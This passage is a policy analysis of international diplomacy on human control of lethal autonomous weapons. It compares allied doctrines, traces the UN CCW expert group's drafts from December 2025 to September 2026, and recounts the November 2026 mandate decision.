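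### Britain, Australia and NATO

Other Western forces use similar phrases, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes several of them. Britain's military rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

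The British wording could be stricter than the American, because oversight suggests that somebody watches the weapon while it works, whereas an officer can exercise judgement entirely before launch. On that reading, the radar munition would fail the British requirement but might meet the American one. However, a British commander could use the term "context-appropriate" to argue that nobody needs to be involved after launch where the area is empty and the enemy is jamming.

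Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, the country's defence pact with Britain and the United States.

These differences could cause trouble when allies fight together. An American commander might offer British troops a munition that had passed every American review, and a British lawyer might still ask who would oversee it after launch. NATO's principles would not resolve the disagreement, because both officers could say that their own level of judgement and care was appropriate.

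## What governments have argued and agreed at the United Nations

Allied officers could settle such arguments more easily if their governments agreed on what human control of a weapon requires. The 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been trying to agree on this in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Any text they adopt is therefore good evidence of what all of them, including the United States, Russia and China, can accept, though it may not reflect what most of them want.

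### From the first talks to a draft

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention in 2014. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2019 the Convention's parties affirmed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that people and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, which leaves room for control that people exercise before launch.

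The Group was more specific in its 2023 report. It said states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators. Defenders of autonomous weapons rely on the same limits. Later that year the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments that wanted opposite outcomes could work on the same text.

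The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. In May 2025 he put the central question to delegations, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. He asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" allows people to exercise control more indirectly in some systems or situations, for instance before the weapon starts to operate on its own.

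Governments can read "context-appropriate" strictly or loosely, as they can the similar British wording. That flexibility helped keep them all in the talks but left the chair's question unanswered. Delegations were still arguing about the phrase that September, as Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025).

### What the December draft asked for

The draft of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS turned the phrase into a list of measures. States should:

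- use the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
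- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The radar munition would satisfy nearly all of the draft's requirements. Its order specifies a type of target, a time limit, a box and a single strike, which are the four limits that the draft names. Nobody can deactivate it after launch, but it can destroy itself, and the draft accepts either. Lawyers assessed the type of target before take-off, and the draft does not say when a human must make the legal assessment. The states that provisionally agreed on this text were therefore prepared to accept a weapon that nobody can contact, as long as its limits were properly set.

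Two passages would make the munition difficult to use over a town. One requires that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate the effects. The other prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as the law requires in the circumstances. A commander who does not know which buildings stand near the radars would struggle to meet either requirement. The four limits alone would let the munition search the town, so these two passages provide most of the protection for the people in the apartment block.

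The draft also said that states should use tests, including realistic simulations, to establish what a weapon can and cannot do, and should instruct commanders and operators accordingly. It added that states should take steps against automation bias and bias in data sets.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft set no maximum area, time or error rate, so a defined perimeter could cover one square kilometre or a thousand. A limit that suited both the open sea and a city would be hard to find, and 128 governments would probably never agree on one.

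### The last week of drafting

The text became stricter at first and was weakened later. The December draft omitted the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Critics noticed the omission at a consultation the next month, which Acheson described in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026). By July the chair's text required all four qualities. For the radar munition, they would mean that its owners can foresee its behaviour, that it behaves that way consistently, that investigators can reconstruct what it did, and that somebody can explain why it chose one radar over another. The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements, along with a duty to test weapons in realistic and variable environments, because it considered them essential to meaningful human control.

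The final session opened on 31 August 2026. The chair told delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to a United Nations transcript. Three days later he circulated a revised text and explained the changes.

The chair removed a paragraph from the December draft that said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to keep working with the text.

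He also softened a passage about understanding a weapon. The new text required only that the weapon "can be understood", because it is hard to ensure that people do understand something. This matters for trust because an engineer who could explain how a classifier behaves in fog would satisfy the requirement, even if the officer who launches the weapon has never seen the test results.

Officially, the Group adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but the meeting ended early the next morning because the chair had proposed to stop the clock. The following week, delegations discussed the result at a preparatory meeting for the November conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Their accounts and a summary by Human Rights Watch (2026) show how much the report had changed since the December draft.

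| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Purpose of that role | To comply with international law, in particular humanitarian law | To comply with international law applicable in armed conflict |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits use | No such prohibition |
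| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and effects | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Changes the system makes to its mission | None of significance without a human | Absent |
| Weapons that engineers have modified | States should review them | Absent |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Absent |
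| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Absent |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Absent |

The final report also omits the four qualities added in 2026. Brazil's delegate complained that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. That is not quite right, because the December draft lacked those words, but it did prohibit weapons with effects that users could not anticipate. Brazil's wider complaint is sound, because the final report has neither the words nor the prohibition.

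Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria's delegate said, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

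According to the chair, some delegations justified at least one of these cuts by arguing that terms such as "predictability" have no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict. That is true, and courts would need time to define them. But armed forces already use such terms. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for AI that is traceable and reliable, so states could have started from existing definitions.

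The word order of the new formula may also matter. During the session, Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The phrase that delegations quoted afterwards, "control and human judgment", applies it only to judgment. Read literally, the phrase does not specify who or what must exercise control. No state proposed this reading, and several referred to human control when describing the report, but a government could try to use the wording as a loophole.

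The commander's limits on target, time and area were less controversial. Nobody who listed what had been lost mentioned these limits at the United Nations meeting, and states had already accepted such limits in 2023. But the ICRC said the report mostly restates general principles and does not turn them into the specific guidance that developers and users need. Panama regretted the lack of operational measures for applying judgement and control in practice. Norway said states still had to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

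These omissions do not change existing law. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and Panama stressed that nobody may read the report as weakening such duties. The omission of this rule matters more for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Turkey, because a shared text would have shown that they accepted it for autonomous weapons.

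### When and how people must exercise control

Turkey gave the plainest answer to the chair's question. A few hours before the Group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This position is close to the defenders' claim. No delegation replied to it in the United Nations transcript, but that is little evidence that the others agreed, since the chair was recording national statements and wanted to finish the text.

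Turkey was not alone, however. At the preparatory meeting, Italy described the report as recognising human judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly". Even the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, has concentrated on which targets people may send these weapons to attack and how well they can predict the effects, and has not asked for a person to watch every mission. Some participants do want a human who can step in. The campaign group Maat for Peace told the meeting that people must be able to intervene immediately and disable a system. But participants mainly disagree about which weapons and targets are suitable for control in advance, and whether states should accept common rules for such control.

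Russia's delegate told a United Nations meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because, in his view, existing law already applies in full. He also thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

Armies have different equipment and doctrine, so some freedom over methods is reasonable. But if each state decides for itself what counts as control, no other state can show that its control was inadequate. In Zaporizhzhia, a Russian operator reportedly sent a drone to a petrol station and let its software choose the target there. Russia could argue that the operator exercised human control by choosing the place. Other governments would then have to condemn the attack under the law on civilian objects rather than the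 rule on human control.

The American delegation praised the paragraphs that explain control and human judgement, which it saw as supporting compliance with humanitarian law. In a 2018 working paper, the United States had argued that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that strikes only what its commander meant to strike would pass this test even if nobody supervised it. But the weapon may encounter a situation that the commander's intention does not cover, such as a van stopping beside a radar.

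The United States also wanted more time. It said that the Group had not agreed on how some existing rules apply, or on when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed more meetings each year, subgroups of specialists, and voluntary exchanges about national practice, because the technology and its use are changing quickly. The Pentagon's rules already require a new approval when a weapon's algorithms or surroundings change substantially. The United States may therefore be reluctant to commit to a common rule less because it objects to such reviews than because it does not want other states to judge them.

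Britain wanted the text to be "legally and operationally sound", and wanted legal, military and technical experts to keep shaping it. It also wanted a new mandate that would preserve the September consensus. This position suits Britain's policy of "context-appropriate human involvement", which a detailed international list could narrow.

China supports developing rules within the Convention, by consensus, and has been more willing than the United States or Russia to discuss a ban, but the ban it has in mind is narrow. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as those that combine five features: they are lethal, no human takes part at any stage of the mission, nobody can end the mission, they strike indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon has all of these features. The radar munition does not learn, and it ends its own mission,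 so the ban would not cover it even if its search area were crowded. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* places China's position within a wider disagreement about whether existing law is enough or states urgently need new rules.

The ICRC thinks they do. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC gives three reasons for the second ban:

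1. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killings, whether of civilians or of fighters who are wounded or surrendering.
2. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.
3. Armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them.

The first reason applies directly to limits set in advance, because it includes the difficulty Nasu raised about the retreating soldiers in Libya. The other two concern what happens when these weapons spread, so they would apply even if a careful army could use them lawfully. Defenders of the weapons could answer that a ban would also rule out uses such as guarding an empty minefield against soldiers, where the risk to anyone else is small.

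Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control, which depends on users' functional understanding of the system. On this view, the change to "can be understood" weakened the link between the test results and the person responsible for a strike. The campaign is right that a commander cannot use knowledge that stays with the manufacturer. But no army could expect every officer to understand a neural network as its engineers do, so any workable rule would have to specify how much understanding is enough.

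Governments have interests at stake, so their positions are not neutral evidence about whether advance limits work. States that build or buy autonomous weapons have reason to prefer flexible wording, while states without them give up little by supporting a ban. Agreement between these groups is more informative, and by September 2026 they had all accepted that control and human judgement are necessary and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This does not commit them to keeping a human in or on the loop. Sari's Lieber Institute article suggested that the Group should concentrate on which parts of target selection people carry out beforehand, but the Group's report still leaves much of that to each state.

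### Large majorities and the consensus rule

Support for negotiations grew through 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft, 66 of them parties to the Convention. By early September, the count had risen to 76 states, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties (about 55%). In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the United Nations General Assembly. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which counted both states that supported a binding protocol and states that were open to one.

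These numbers measure different things. A state can vote for a resolution without wanting a treaty, and being open to a protocol is weaker than promising to sign one. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty, so it has some reason to count generously. Even so, the counts show that a majority of the Convention's parties wanted to move from discussion to negotiation.

The General Assembly can act by majority, so neither the United States nor Russia can veto its resolutions, but those resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly can also take up matters that the Geneva talks leave out. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, governments have since 2023 paid growing attention to military AI in general, in the Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits. Decision-support software belongs in those discussions because the Geneva definition does not cover it.

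The Convention requires consensus, so the states that most need to be bound can block rules that would bind them. Singapore gave the best argument for accepting this when its delegate said at the United Nations meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. South Africa and South Korea opposed moving the talks elsewhere because separate processes could produce competing sets of rules.

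Governments have avoided the same obstacle before by negotiating the landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munition ban of 2008 outside the Convention. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The treaties restrict their members, but they did not stop Russia from using both weapons in Ukraine. Panama mentioned Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference to negotiate a new protocol, but getting the major military powers to accept that protocol would be no easier.

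Many delegations were frustrated that the talks had led only to more talks. Ireland said that extending the old mandate was no longer appropriate, and Brazil called it unacceptable. Panama proposed that the Group meet for no more than five days if it was going to repeat itself. The ICRC's delegate said the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". But India wanted enough time to continue deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technology, and Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

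Norway and Switzerland sought a compromise instrument that would combine binding rules with political commitments. States could, for instance, ban the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and put advice on testing and training into guidelines that engineers could update. This division suits the subject because the duty to limit a weapon's effects changes little from decade to decade, while good methods for testing classifiers change every year.

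### The decision of 21 November 2026

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

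The attempt to secure a mandate for a binding treaty failed shortly before five on Saturday morning, after all-night talks. The conference then adopted a weaker mandate, which gives experts two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The mandate's length is closer to what the seven states wanted than to the American proposal. Neither side prevailed on whether the instrument will be legally binding, which remains undecided.

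Accounts of the same decision differ. In its headline, Bot Mutiny calls it a collapse and blames Russian objections. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. But *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, treats the decision as a step towards an international agreement.

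The wording supports both readings. The new mandate calls for an instrument by a deadline, where the old one called only for elements of one. That is real progress after twelve years of talks under the Convention, and the United States, Russia and China all let it pass. But the pessimists can point out that "without prejudging its nature" has survived in substance. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore take part for two years, help write the text, and then insist that it remain a declaration.

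The Convention's recent history gives reason for pessimism. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian noted that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties agreed on a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war. However, few observers could have been sure in August that the Group would agree on a definition, and it did so within a week.

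Work under the new mandate begins in 2027. The experts can start from the September report, but they will probably spend much of their time on what it left out. They have to decide whether a weapon must be predictable and how to measure that, whether states may let it search for people, and who must approve a change to its targets or software. Even a declaration could influence armies if it answered these questions precisely, because military lawyers and allies could hold commanders to it. A treaty that only repeated the September wording would bind states to little they do not already accept.

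The previous mandate gave the Group ten days of formal meetings a year. At that rate, it would have twenty days to settle the questions it left open in the previous thirty, and any of the 128 states could still withhold its agreement.
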